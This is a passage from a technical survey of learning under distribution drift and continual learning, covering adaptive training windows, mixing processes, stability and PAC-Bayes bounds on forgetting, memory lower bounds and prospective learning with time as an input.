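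2. For each window $k$, find the parameters $\hat\theta_k$ with the lowest average loss on it.
3. For every shorter window $i$, compute how much worse $\hat\theta_k$ does than $\hat\theta_i$ on the last $i$ periods.
4. Accept window $k$ if each of these gaps is below a threshold $\tau(i)$. The threshold is of order $d\log n/(Bi)$ for strongly convex expected losses and $\sqrt{d\log n/(Bi)}$ if the losses are only Lipschitz, meaning that their slope is bounded.
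5. Use the longest accepted window, and discard all older data.

The learner therefore uses more data unless doing so gives a clearly worse solution for the recent past. When the learner estimates a mean with the loss $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$, the gap in step 3 is half the squared difference between the two averages, so the test checks whether they agree to within sampling error. In the regression whose inputs spread from $\pm1$ to $\pm3$, every window gives a slope near 2, so the test accepts the longest one. A test based on discrepancy would eventually detect the change in inputs and discard the old data needlessly.

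In their analysis, Huang and Wang call two losses $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-close if the excess loss of any parameters under one is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times their excess loss under the other plus $\delta$, and vice versa. In the regression, $\delta$ is zero and $e^\varepsilon$ is 9. The change in the inputs therefore multiplies the error bound by a constant but adds no drift term, and the error can still go to zero.

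For strongly convex losses, they divide the path of the minimiser into quasi-stationary segments. A stretch of $k$ periods counts as one segment if the minimisers in it differ by at most order $\sqrt{d/(Bk)}$, the typical sampling error of an estimate from that many periods. If the path has $J$ segments, dynamic regret is of order $J(1+d/B)$, up to logarithms. This can be much smaller than a bound based on path length. Their examples, worked out for a million steps with $d=B=1$, all have a path length of about 1,000:

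| Movement of the minimiser | Segments |
|---|---|
| Back and forth by 0.001 at every step | 1 |
| Jumps of size 1 for the first 1,000 steps, then none | about 1,000 |
| Ramps of 0.001 per step that last 100 steps each | about 10,000 |

The path-length bound gives regret of order 10,000 in all three cases. For a steady drift of 0.001 per step, a segment lasts about 100 steps and contributes regret of order 1. The average regret is then about 0.01, or $\Delta^{2/3}$, which matches the tracking floor.

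Huang and Wang also tested the method on electricity demand and on staffing decisions based on emergency visits in New York City. In the staffing problem, using data from more than six months earlier doubled the cost compared with using only the previous week. The adaptive window reduced the cost by 3% to 64%, depending on the method it was compared with. The method needs no information about the drift, but the theorem requires a sufficiently large constant in the thresholds, and how large it must be depends on the noise and the curvature.

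Later work has refined the idea for particular problems. Mazzetto and Upfal's threshold uses a worst-case sampling error, which can be far too large for easy distributions. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, estimates this error from the data when learning the probabilities of discrete outcomes, even if infinitely many outcomes are possible. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) replaces the window with wavelet denoising, which also requires no knowledge of the drift. It describes a sequence by its differences over blocks of various lengths and removes differences too small to distinguish from noise.

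*Beyond Aggregate Drift* (2026) studies federated learning, in which several devices train a model together, and gives each device its own window. It uses separate validation data to choose from a finite set of window combinations, and does not claim to replace Mazzetto and Upfal's more general result.

### Dependence and drift together

All these guarantees for unknown drift assume independent examples or batches, but a real stream may be both dependent and drifting. For processes that mix but are not stationary, Kuznetsov and Mohri (2014) bounded the loss at a future time by the average loss on all past data. According to *Mixture of Online and Offline Experts for Non-stationary Time Series* (2022), they handled the dependence by selecting subsamples, and in 2015 they replaced the mixing assumption with conditions on the discrepancies between distributions.

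Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, point out that results of this kind generally require the size of the drift at every step, or a constant upper bound on it. Their own method combines a window with the spacing idea behind the blocking argument. The learner takes every $k$-th example from the last $m$ steps, stopping $k$ steps before the present, and minimises the average loss on this sample. Without constants, the excess loss is at most

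$$mD+\sqrt{\frac{dk}{m}}+\frac mk\,\beta(k),$$

where $\beta(k)$ is the mixing coefficient. Dependence thus leaves only $m/k$ examples in the window, and the last term is the price of treating them as independent.

For a fixed spacing $k$, the window that balances the first two terms is $k^{1/3}$ times as long as with independent data, and the error bound is larger by the same factor. Suppose the running example mixes as slowly as the two-state chain with switching probability 0.01. A spacing of 300 steps keeps the last term below 0.02, but the best window is then about 4,200 steps and contains only 14 usable examples. The bound rises from 0.19 to about 1.3, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. The distribution would have to drift 300 times more slowly to bring the first two terms back to 0.19.

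The main theorem of Hanneke and Yang assumes that the total drift over $T$ steps grows at most like $T^a$ with $a<1$, and that $\beta(k)$ falls at least as fast as $k^{-q}$. The learner needs to know $a$ and $q$, but not the individual drifts. Its cumulative excess loss over the best hypothesis at each step is then of order

$$T^{\,(3+(2+a)q)/(3+3q)},$$

which grows more slowly than $T$, so the average excess loss goes to zero. For $a=\frac12$ and $q=2$, the window after a million steps is 215 steps long and the learner uses every tenth example. The average excess loss falls only as $T^{-1/9}$, so a run ten times as long reduces it by less than a quarter. Hanneke and Yang do not know whether this rate is optimal. In the stationary case it is worse than the best known rate.

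In this theorem, drift means a change over time in the marginal distribution of each example, which ignores the examples before it. Like the bounds for stationary mixing data, the theorem therefore does not cover how well a learner could predict the next example from the latest ones.

Adaptive windows also exist for some dependent data. *Online Learning for Autoregressive Multilayer Stochastic Block Models under Stationarity and Non-Stationarity* (2026) studies networks whose current links depend on earlier ones. Its algorithm shortens the window after a jump or substantial drift and lengthens it in stable periods. The result relies on a specific model of how the network evolves.

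### A jump, slow drift and a recurring distribution

A simple test shows where recent windows work and where they fail. The learner estimates the mean of the next observation from 10,000 independent past observations with variance 1. In one stream, the mean jumped from 0 to 1 exactly 200 steps ago. In another, it rises by 0.001 per step. In the last, it alternates between 0 and 1 every 1,000 steps and most recently switched 200 steps ago. The table gives the expected squared error in the estimated mean:

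| Stream | Last 100 | Last 1,000 | All 10,000 | Best recent window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.010 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.005 |
| Slow drift | 0.013 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.012 |
| Recurring | 0.010 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

**After a jump**, the best window starts at the jump. A theorem that assumes the same $D$ for every step doesn't help, because $D$ must be as large as the jump. The adaptive bounds are much better because they depend on the distributions within the window, but detecting the jump takes time. If the threshold in Huang and Wang's test is $(\ln n)/i$, and we ignore sampling fluctuations, the test rejects a window of 1,000 or more about 20 steps after a jump of size 1. It takes about 75 steps to reject a window twice as long as the time since the jump. For a jump of 0.1, both times are about a hundred times longer, but using the old data also does much less harm.

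Under slow drift, the best window is 126 steps. A window of 100 steps gives almost the same error, so the choice does not need to be exact. The bounds describe this case best because data become steadily less useful as they age.

**When a distribution recurs**, an observation's age is a poor guide to its usefulness. Half of the 10,000 observations come from the current distribution, and averaging only those would reduce the squared error to 0.0002, 25 times less than the best recent window achieves. But 4,800 of them came before the last switch and are separated from the recent ones by 1,000 observations from the other distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm stops extending the window once it detects a difference, so it cannot skip that block and use the older data, which Huang and Wang's efficient version has already deleted.

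Training on the whole history gives an estimate that settles near 0.5, which is wrong in both phases. Lanzillota and colleagues find that the solution for a fixed window keeps moving as data accumulate, unlike the solution for the full history. Each new observation shifts an average over the last $W$ observations by $1/W$ of the difference between that observation and the one that drops out. A windowed average can therefore follow a recurring distribution, but it has to relearn the mean after every switch.

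Weighting past data by similarity instead of age can avoid this. Give the observation from step $s$ a weight $w_s$, with the weights summing to one. The two parts of the error bound then become, roughly,

$$\sqrt{d\sum_s w_s^2}\;+\;\sum_s w_s\operatorname{disc}(P_s,P_t).$$

A recent window is the special case that gives weight $1/r$ to each of the last $r$ examples. In the recurring stream, the best weights are equal on all 5,000 observations from the current distribution and zero elsewhere, which removes the drift term.

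Mohri and Muñoz Medina propose an algorithm that combines the models a learner produced at different times, giving more weight to those from distributions similar to the current one. In a simulated regression with gradually changing inputs and coefficients, it had lower error than an equal average of all past models or of the last 100. However, they supplied the algorithm with the true discrepancies between the distributions.

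In practice, the learner has to estimate these discrepancies. Mohri and Muñoz Medina suggest comparing unlabelled inputs from different times. This is possible, for instance, when a spam filter receives many messages a day and their distribution changes only between days. The method works only if the correct labelling function is fixed and lies in or near the hypothesis class. If the same inputs return with different labels, the estimated discrepancy is zero and the algorithm gives full weight to misleading data.

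The learner must also have kept the old data or models. Drift bounds give no reason to keep them before the distribution returns, because they measure the loss only under the current distribution. A learner that has forgotten everything older than its window can still satisfy them.

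## Bounds on forgetting over a sequence of tasks

Unlike drift bounds, bounds on forgetting limit how much the loss on earlier tasks can rise while the learner trains on later ones.

### Population forgetting

Suppose a learner trains on $T$ tasks in turn and has parameters $\theta_i$ after task $i$. Write $F_i$ for the expected loss on new examples from task $i$, and $\hat F_i$ for the average loss on its $n$ training examples. Population forgetting is

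$$\Phi_T=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb E\big[F_i(\theta_T)-F_i(\theta_i)\big],$$

the average rise in a task's expected loss between the end of training on it and the end of the sequence. Because the loss is on new examples, a learner cannot keep forgetting low just by memorising its old training data.

The average loss on past tasks includes only the final losses $F_i(\theta_T)$, so it can rank learners differently from forgetting. A classifier whose error on the first task rises from 5% just after learning it to 25% at the end has forgotten 20 percentage points. One whose error is 50% at both points has forgotten nothing, but its final error is higher. A learner that never changes its parameters also has zero forgetting.

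Backward transfer usually means the change in test accuracy on old tasks, so forgetting appears as a negative number. *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Friedman and Meir, 2024) instead uses the term for the average loss on past tasks.

### Two generalisation gaps and empirical forgetting

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, bound population forgetting for SGD without assuming a particular kind of model. They split the rise in expected loss on each earlier task into three parts:

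$$F_i(\theta_T)-F_i(\theta_i)=\underbrace{F_i(\theta_T)-\hat F_i(\theta_T)}_{\text{cross-task gap}}+\underbrace{\hat F_i(\theta_T)-\hat F_i(\theta_i)}_{\text{empirical forgetting}}-\underbrace{\big[F_i(\theta_i)-\hat F_i(\theta_i)\big]}_{\text{within-task gap}}.$$

The two gaps are the generalisation gaps on task $i$ at the end of the sequence and right after training on that task. Empirical forgetting is the rise in the task's training loss.

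Suppose the training loss rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the expected loss from 0.3 to 0.5. The cross-task gap is then 0.1, empirical forgetting is 0.3 and the within-task gap is 0.2, so forgetting is $0.1+0.3-0.2=0.2$. Zheng and colleagues add the sizes of the two gaps instead of subtracting the within-task gap from the cross-task gap. Their method would give 0.6 here even if we knew each part exactly.

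### Swapping one example

They bound the gaps using algorithmic stability, which Hardt, Recht and Singer applied to SGD in 2016. The method compares two runs of SGD with the same starting point and the same random choices, but with one of the $n$ examples in task $i$ replaced in the second run. If the swap hardly changes the final model's loss on any example, the model does about as well on new examples as on those it trained on. More precisely, the expected generalisation gap is at most the largest expected change in loss that a swap can cause.

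Suppose the loss on every example is convex and smooth, its gradients are at most $G$ long, and the step sizes are at most $2/L$. At each step of task $i$, SGD picks the swapped example with probability $1/n$, and the distance between the two runs then grows by at most $2\gamma G$. Otherwise both runs take a step on the same convex loss, which never moves them further apart. Adding up the steps of task $i$ and converting distance into loss gives

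$$\text{gap}\le\frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{task }i}\gamma_t .$$

Both runs use the same data in later tasks, so the distance between them cannot grow. The cross-task gap therefore has the same bound as the within-task gap, however many tasks follow.

The argument requires i.i.d. data within each task and independence between tasks, because replacing an example with a freshly drawn one must leave the distribution of the data unchanged. In a stream where successive readings tend to be similar, a freshly drawn reading would lack that similarity to its neighbours, so the distribution would change. The argument also assumes bounded gradients, which excludes squared loss unless the parameters and data stay in a bounded region.

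### Gradient alignment

For empirical forgetting, consider one SGD step on a later task $\tau$. Smoothness implies that the expected change in the old task's training loss is at most

$$-\gamma\,\big\langle\nabla\hat F_i(\theta),\nabla\hat F_\tau(\theta)\big\rangle+\tfrac12L\gamma^2G^2 .$$

Training on the new task tends to help the old one when the inner product of the two gradients is positive, and to harm it when the inner product is negative. Zheng and colleagues add up these inner products over all later steps, weighted by step size, and call the expected total $A_i$ the cumulative gradient alignment. Empirical forgetting on task $i$ is then at most $-A_i$ plus a second-order term, $\frac12LG^2\sum\gamma_t^2$. This part of the proof does not require convexity.

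The theorem does not bound $A_i$. Suppose the old loss is $\frac12\theta^2$, the new one is $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$, and the learner moves from 0 to 1 in tiny steps. Then $-A_i$ is $\frac12$, which equals the rise in the old loss. In general, the change in a loss along a path is the integral of its gradient along that path, so $A_i$ mostly restates the forgetting we want to predict. To predict forgetting before training, we need to know how the tasks are related.

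### Three step-size schedules

The step size can stay constant at $c$, fall as $c/t$ within each task and restart at $c$ for the next, or fall as $c/k$ across all tasks, where $t$ counts steps in the current task and $k$ counts steps since the start of the first. The bounds below are for task $i$, with convex losses and $N$ steps per task. The numerical values are for the fifth of ten tasks, with $N=3{,}550$, $n=4{,}500$, $c=0.1$ and $G=L=1$.

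| Step size | Bound on each gap | Second-order term in empirical forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $2cG^2N/n=0.16$ | $\frac12Lc^2G^2N(T-i)=89$ |
| Restarted | $2cG^2\ln(eN)/n=0.0004$ | $\frac12Lc^2G^2(2-\frac1N)(T-i)=0.05$ |
| Continuous decay | $\frac{2cG^2}{n}\ln\frac{i}{i-1}=0.00001$ | $\frac12Lc^2G^2\big(\frac1{iN}-\frac1{TN}\big)\approx10^{-7}$ |

Continuous decay has by far the smallest bounds, but it almost stops learning. The step sizes in task $i$ add up to at most $c\ln\frac{i}{i-1}$, so the parameters can move at most $G$ times that sum, however long the task lasts. In the tenth task of this example, this limit is about 0.01, compared with 355 for a constant step size.

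Without convexity, a gradient step can also push the two runs apart when they use the same example, by a factor of up to $1+\gamma L$. With restarted step sizes, the product of these factors over one later task is at most $(eN)^{cL}$. After $T-i$ later tasks it is at most $(eN)^{cL(T-i)}$, which grows exponentially with the number of tasks. With continuous decay it is at most $(T/i)^{cL}$. In the same example, but with a non-convex loss between 0 and 1, the cross-task gap for the first task has these bounds:

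| Later tasks | Restarted | Continuous decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.0009 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.0009 |

The values in both columns cannot exceed $N/n$, which is 0.79 here, because the probability that SGD ever draws the swapped example is at most $N/n$. Once $N$ exceeds $n$, this limit is above 1 and is useless. Zheng and colleagues give no non-convex stability bound for constant step sizes.

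### Experiments on image classification

Zheng and colleagues tested the schedules on two image datasets. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on Split CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks of ten classes each, and the deeper ResNet-18 on Split MiniImageNet, which has 20 tasks of five classes each. They varied training from 10 to 100 passes over each task's data and, on CIFAR, the initial step size from 0.001 to 0.1. They ran each CIFAR setting with three random seeds.

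The two decaying schedules generally had smaller generalisation gaps and less forgetting than a constant step size. Continuous decay kept forgetting close to zero on CIFAR but had the lowest final accuracy of the three schedules. The smallest initial step size and the fewest passes generally led to the least forgetting, though not necessarily to better accuracy. The results on MiniImageNet were similar.

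In another test on CIFAR, the researchers increased the training examples per task from 500 to 4,500 while keeping the number of updates at 3,550. Both generalisation gaps shrank, as expected from the $1/n$ in the bounds. The experiments used small batches, whereas the theorems assume one example per step.

The measured gradient alignment was less useful for predicting forgetting. With a constant step size, forgetting was generally greater than under the decaying schedules, even though the alignment was large and positive, especially for early tasks. Alignment alone would suggest that later training helped these tasks, so the effects of curvature must have outweighed it. The measured alignment closely matched empirical forgetting only under continuous decay, where the steps are tiny.

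Zheng and colleagues also compared ordinary training with Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which stores old examples and changes each update so that it does not conflict with the gradient of any old task. GEM had the highest accuracy and the least forgetting under constant and restarted step sizes, and its advantage was larger under the constant one. When the step size decayed continuously, GEM, a variant that needs less computation, and ordinary training all forgot almost nothing but had low accuracy.

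### An exact formula for linear regression

In linear regression, we can calculate how forgetting depends on the relation between tasks. Friedman and Meir credit Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) with characterising this dependence exactly under specific assumptions. The calculation is short when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the model has more parameters than a task has examples ($p>n+1$).

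Let task $t$ have best parameters $\theta^*_t$ and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and start from $\theta_0=0$. The excess squared error on task $i$ is the squared distance to $\theta^*_i$. As before, training to convergence changes the parameters only along directions that occur in the task's inputs. These $n$ random directions contain on average a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of any vector. With $r=1-n/p$, the expected squared distance therefore follows

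$$\mathbb E\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*_i\rVert^2=r\,\mathbb E\lVert\theta_{t-1}-\theta^*_i\rVert^2+(1-r)\lVert\theta^*_t-\theta^*_i\rVert^2+\frac{n\sigma^2}{p-n-1},$$

and after $T$ tasks it is

$$r^T\lVert\theta^*_i\rVert^2+(1-r)\sum_{j=1}^T r^{T-j}\lVert\theta^*_j-\theta^*_i\rVert^2+\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{p-n-1}\,(1-r^T).$$

Subtracting the same expression with $T=i$ gives the forgetting on task $i$. For two tasks without noise, it is

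$$\frac np\Big(\lVert\theta^*_2-\theta^*_1\rVert^2-r\lVert\theta^*_1\rVert^2\Big).$$

With $p=1000$, $n=100$ and best parameters of length 1, forgetting is $-0.09$ if the two tasks are identical, because the second task provides more data about the first. If their best parameters are perpendicular, forgetting is $+0.11$. It is zero when the angle between them is about 57 degrees, so even quite different tasks can help each other when each has too little data.

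In a long sequence, the weights $r^{T-j}$ fade over about $p/n$ tasks, which is ten here. Adding parameters slows forgetting but also slows learning, because each task removes only a fraction $n/p$ of the error. The formula relies on every task having the same Gaussian inputs. In the earlier example of the turning lines, the inputs change gradually from task to task, and forgetting is much worse.

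### PAC-Bayes bounds

Friedman and Meir make no assumption about the form of the model. They use the PAC-Bayes framework, in which a learner chooses a probability distribution $Q$ over predictors instead of a single predictor. The bound includes a penalty for moving $Q$ away from an initial distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new task, the initial distribution is $Q_{\text{old}}$, the one learned so far.

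For losses between 0 and 1, $n$ i.i.d. examples of the new task and any fixed $\lambda>0$, the following holds for all $Q$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathbb E_Q F_{\text{old}}\le\mathbb E_Q\hat F_{\text{new}}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_{\text{old}})+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_{\text{old}}}\,e^{\lambda(F_{\text{old}}(h)-F_{\text{new}}(h))}.$$

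The left side is the loss on the old task, and the first term on the right is the training loss on the new one. The last term accounts for the disagreement between the two tasks. Subtracting the old task's pre-update loss from both sides gives a bound on forgetting.

The disagreement term can dominate. With $n=10{,}000$, a divergence of 5 and $\delta=0.05$, the two middle terms are smallest at $\lambda=800$, where they add up to 0.02. But if 1% of the predictors under $Q_{\text{old}}$ have a loss 0.5 higher on the old task than on the new one, and the rest do equally well on both, the disagreement term at $\lambda=800$ is 0.49. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces it but increases the divergence term, and more data on the new task does not remove this trade-off.

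Calculating the disagreement term also requires the expected loss on the old task, whose data the learner may no longer have. But the term does not depend on $Q$, so the learner can ignore it when minimising the bound. This gives a practical algorithm that minimises the new training loss plus $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert Q_{\text{old}})/\lambda$.

Friedman and Meir tested this algorithm on sequences of 100 artificial classification tasks, each with its own dividing line. They used old test data to evaluate the bounds. All numbers in the table are percentages:

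| Dividing lines | Loss on past tasks | Bound | Forgetting | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10° of a fixed angle | 3.2 | 5.3 | −11.5 | −9.4 |
| Each within 10° of the last | 2.8 | 4.8 | −10.6 | −8.6 |
| Perpendicular after task 50 | 10.2 | 12.0 | −7.4 | −5.6 |

The bounds are within about two points of the measured values. Forgetting is negative because the network got better at old tasks as its shared layers improved. Each task had its own output layer, which may explain why gradual change did so little harm here. The learner in the turning-lines example, by contrast, has one set of parameters for all tasks.

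They also prove a bound that does not get worse as tasks are added and does not depend on their order. The learner must multiply each predictor's weight by $e^{-\lambda\hat F}$ for every task, so the order of the tasks does not affect the final weights. The bound also requires that predictors that do well on one task tend to do well on the rest. But apart from a sampling term, it only limits the loss to that of the initial distribution before training. A bound that goes to zero requires a stronger correlation between the tasks.

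### Tasks whose inputs depend on earlier ones

Peng and colleagues want to avoid disagreement terms like the one in Friedman and Meir's bound. Multiplying a task's inputs by a large factor $s$, as in the earlier example with Gaussian inputs, can make a bound with such a term useless. The squared error of a wrong linear predictor then grows with $s^2$, even though the larger inputs make wrong predictors easier to detect.

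The model of Peng and colleagues has one true function $f^*$ for all tasks, and each input is a fixed, possibly unknown transformation of earlier inputs:

$$y_t=f^*(x_t)+\text{noise},\qquad x_t=g_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

For example, $g_t$ might rotate an image or rearrange its pixels, as in two common tests of continual learning. The first task has $m$ independent examples, and every later task uses transformed versions of those same $m$ examples. Examples are therefore independent within a task but dependent across tasks.

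The proof uses the ratio of the fourth moment of a predictor's error to the square of its second moment, rather than a distance between distributions. Multiplying the inputs by $s$ leaves this ratio unchanged. For linear predictors and Gaussian inputs, it is 3 even if $s=10^{10}$. The scale matters only when the proof approximates the infinite set of predictors by a finite grid. Larger inputs require a finer grid, but the bound contains only the logarithm of the number of grid points, so it grows with $\ln s$, which is about 23 for $s=10^{10}$.

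**For replay**, suppose the learner stores $n_t$ examples of task $t$, gives all tasks equal weight and finds the exact minimiser of the combined loss. Its squared error in estimating $f^*$, averaged over the $T$ tasks, is then of order

$$\frac{p}{T\min_t n_t}$$

for a model with $p$ parameters, leaving out logarithms and factors for the noise and the spread of the inputs. With 1,000 stored examples from each of ten tasks, the error is of the same order as for 10,000 examples of a single task. If the numbers of stored examples differ, weighting the tasks in proportion to them replaces the denominator by the total number stored.

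In distillation, the learner stores inputs and penalises a new model for changing the old model's outputs on them. The guarantee is much weaker than for replay. The proof weights a task $k$ steps back by $4^{-k}$ to prevent errors from building up exponentially, so if every task has the same number of stored examples, the bound for a task five steps back is $4^5=1024$ times the bound for the current one. The factor $p$ also becomes $pT$. Peng and colleagues note that replay usually does better in experiments too.

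The assumptions of these theorems exclude much of what makes forgetting difficult. Every task must distinguish $f^*$ from all other candidates, and the learner must store more examples of each task than the model has parameters. Under these conditions, the current task alone would be enough to estimate $f^*$ accurately, and replay mainly makes the estimate more precise. In the projection examples, by contrast, each task leaves many directions undetermined, and forgetting occurs in those directions. Peng and colleagues leave models with more parameters than stored examples to future work.

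### What limited memory rules out

*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) examines how much a learner must store to do well on every past task. It calls a learner optimal if, after every task, its parameters meet some criterion, such as a loss below a threshold, on all tasks so far. Each task then has a set of acceptable parameters, and the learner must always find a point in all of these sets. The definition therefore assumes that such a point exists.

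Suppose the only possible parameters are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the tasks so far have ruled out all but 37 and 80. A learner that uses 37 must also remember that 80 is still acceptable, because the next task may rule out 37. Since any non-empty subset of the 100 numbers might remain, the learner needs about 100 bits of memory. Knoblauch and colleagues say a learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct, from what it has stored, at least one representative of every group of equivalent solutions that past tasks have not ruled out. Their theorem that such memory is necessary assumes a range of possible tasks wide enough to single out any such group, and technical conditions on what the learner stores.

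A linear model with $d$ parameters can remember every task perfectly without storing the data. If the model must fit every task exactly, the remaining solutions form an affine subspace, which a $d\times d$ matrix and a vector describe completely. Recursive least squares stores this kind of information, and the amount does not grow with the number of tasks.

Knoblauch and colleagues also state that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They illustrate this with a linear model that must predict every example to within $\varepsilon$. This illustration does not support the claim, because if the learner keeps its examples, the requirements are linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. The problem is hard in the worst case for neural networks, but fitting a network to a single data set is also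 hard in the worst case.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, calculate how much memory is necessary in the PAC setting. A learner passes once through its tasks and may draw as many examples as it likes from each. One hypothesis in the class is correct for all tasks, and the learner must end with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every one. They prove that for some classes with VC dimension of order $d$, any such learner needs memory of order

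$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}\ \text{bits}$$

for $k+1$ tasks, where $b$ is the number of bits in one input. This is about as much as storing a separate training set for every task. The correct hypothesis itself takes only about $db$ bits to write down. For $d=100$, $b=1000$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $k=100$, the difference is between about 125 megabytes and 12.5 kilobytes, ignoring constants.

The proof constructs tasks whose importance becomes clear only later. In a simplified version, each of the first $k$ tasks contains a few secret points, all labelled positive, so a learner could classify them all correctly by always answering "positive". The last task contains many negative points from the region of one earlier task, chosen at random. To separate the two kinds of point, the learner needs that earlier task's secret points. It could not know in advance which task would be chosen, so it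 must have remembered the secret points of all of them. (Storing the negative points instead would take even more memory.) The target is fixed throughout, so the difficulty comes entirely from seeing the tasks in sequence with limited memory.

Going through the sequence repeatedly greatly reduces the memory required. With $c$ passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs memory of order $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}\,db$, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, the factor multiplying $db$ falls from 10,000 for one pass to 100 for four passes and 10 for eight. The algorithm trains a series of simple predictors, giving more weight each time to examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by a vote. The combined predictor may lie outside the original class. This is essential because, for some classes, a learner that must choose a hypothesis from the class itself still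 needs memory of order $kdb/(c^3\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors.

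## Predicting where the target will be

A tracker corrects its parameters only after the target has moved, so it always lags behind. If the movement follows a pattern, a learner can instead forecast where the target will be next.

### Following and forecasting

Suppose the input $x$ is 1 or $-1$ and the rule for the label $y$ flips at every step, with $y=x$ at odd times and $y=-x$ at even times. A fixed predictor is right half the time. A learner that copies the last rule is always wrong. Training on a recent window, which works for gradual drift, doesn't help because the window contains examples of both rules. A learner that uses the time step as an input can be right at every step.

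In the model $\hat y=\theta x$, the target (the best $\theta$) alternates between 1 and $-1$. If we include time in the model, as $\hat y=\theta\,(-1)^{t+1}x$, the best $\theta$ is 1 at every step. The target is then fixed, so the ordinary convergence results for a shared minimiser apply.

The gain from forecasting depends on how often the rule changes. If it flips every 20 steps, copying the last rule is wrong only 5% of the time. Harder tasks take longer to relearn. In an earlier paper, De Silva and colleagues alternated two classification tasks with opposite labels every 500 steps. Online gradient descent's error jumped at each switch, then slowly fell as the learner undid what it had learned. A learner that minimised the average loss on all past data learned one task and failed on the other.

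### What a prospective learner has to do

De Silva and colleagues formalised this problem as prospective learning. The data come from a stochastic process, which may have any pattern of dependence and drift. After seeing the examples up to time $t$, the learner outputs a whole sequence of predictors $h=(h_1,h_2,\dots)$, one for each time step. Its loss is the average over the entire future, and its prospective risk is the expected value of that loss given the past:

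$$\bar\ell_t(h)=\limsup_{\tau\to\infty}\frac1\tau\sum_{s=t+1}^{t+\tau}\ell\big(s,h_s(x_s),y_s\big),\qquad R_t(h)=\mathbb E\big[\bar\ell_t(h)\mid z_1,\dots,z_t\big].$$

The limsup is the ordinary limit if the average converges, and otherwise the highest value that the average keeps coming close to. The prospective Bayes risk, $R^*_t$, is the lowest achievable risk. A family of processes is strongly learnable if there is a learner whose risk, for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*_t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ from some time onwards. That time must be the same for every process in the family. Weak learnability requires only that the learner beat chance by a fixed margin.

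The lowest achievable error depends on how far ahead the learner must predict. Take a two-state chain that switches with probability 0.9 at each step. A learner that knows the chain can predict the next state with an error of 10%. Far into the future, the two states are almost equally likely, so the Bayes risk averaged over all future steps is 50%, and random guessing is optimal. De Silva and colleagues therefore also consider a discounted loss, in which each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The Bayes risk is then 35.7%.

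### Prospective empirical risk minimisation

Standard empirical risk minimisation picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on past data. The prospective version does the same for sequences of predictors:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \max_{u\le m\le t}\ \frac1m\sum_{s=1}^m\ell\big(s,h_s(x_s),y_s\big).$$

The maximum over $m$ estimates the limsup. Setting $u=t$ leaves the average past loss. In practice, the method amounts to training an ordinary model with time as an extra input.

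De Silva and colleagues proved that this learner's risk converges to the Bayes risk under three assumptions:

- The process belongs to a finite family, although the learner need not know which member it is.
- The class $\mathcal H$ grows with the amount of data, and its best sequence approaches the Bayes risk.
- Loss on the past approaches loss on the future for all sequences in the class at once.

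The last assumption replaces the i.i.d. premise that past and future share a distribution. A second theorem shows that suitable classes exist whenever some countable collection of sequences comes arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk.

Assuming a finite family is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose the rule either flips forever or flips until step one million and then freezes. The first million examples don't distinguish the two cases. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees good predictions only from some time onwards, and that time may come after the freeze. If the rule could freeze at any step, no single time would work for the whole family.

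The proof that ignoring time can fail adds noise to the flipping-label example. Because the two label distributions are opposites, a fixed predictor's error rates on them sum to 1 and so average ½, however much data the learner has. In a milder example, $x$ can also be 0, and the labels flip only when $x = 0$. Without label noise, the best fixed predictor is wrong on one example in six, which is better than chance but above the Bayes risk of zero.

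### Experiments with time as an input

De Silva and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data whose labels flip every 20 steps, on the MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of object photographs. For the images they used four tasks (classes 1–5, 4–7, 6–9 and 8–10) and switched to the next every 10 steps. They numbered the labels from 1 within each task, so an image from class 4 has label 4 in the first task and label 1 in the second.

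The chance error is 0.5 on the synthetic data and 0.742 on the images. The risk of the time-aware networks converged to zero on the synthetic data and fell steeply towards the Bayes risk on both image collections. Online SGD, a Bayesian continual-learning method and training on all past data without time did far worse. These methods had little chance of doing well, because the researchers froze each method's latest predictor and tested it on the whole future. If classes are equally common within a task, no fixed predictor can get below an error of 0.35 on the image tasks, even if it recognises every image. The comparison shows that time is a useful input for long-range prediction, but not how well a tracker would do if it kept updating. The researchers also plotted the error at each step on the synthetic data, and for many of the online methods it spiked at the switches.

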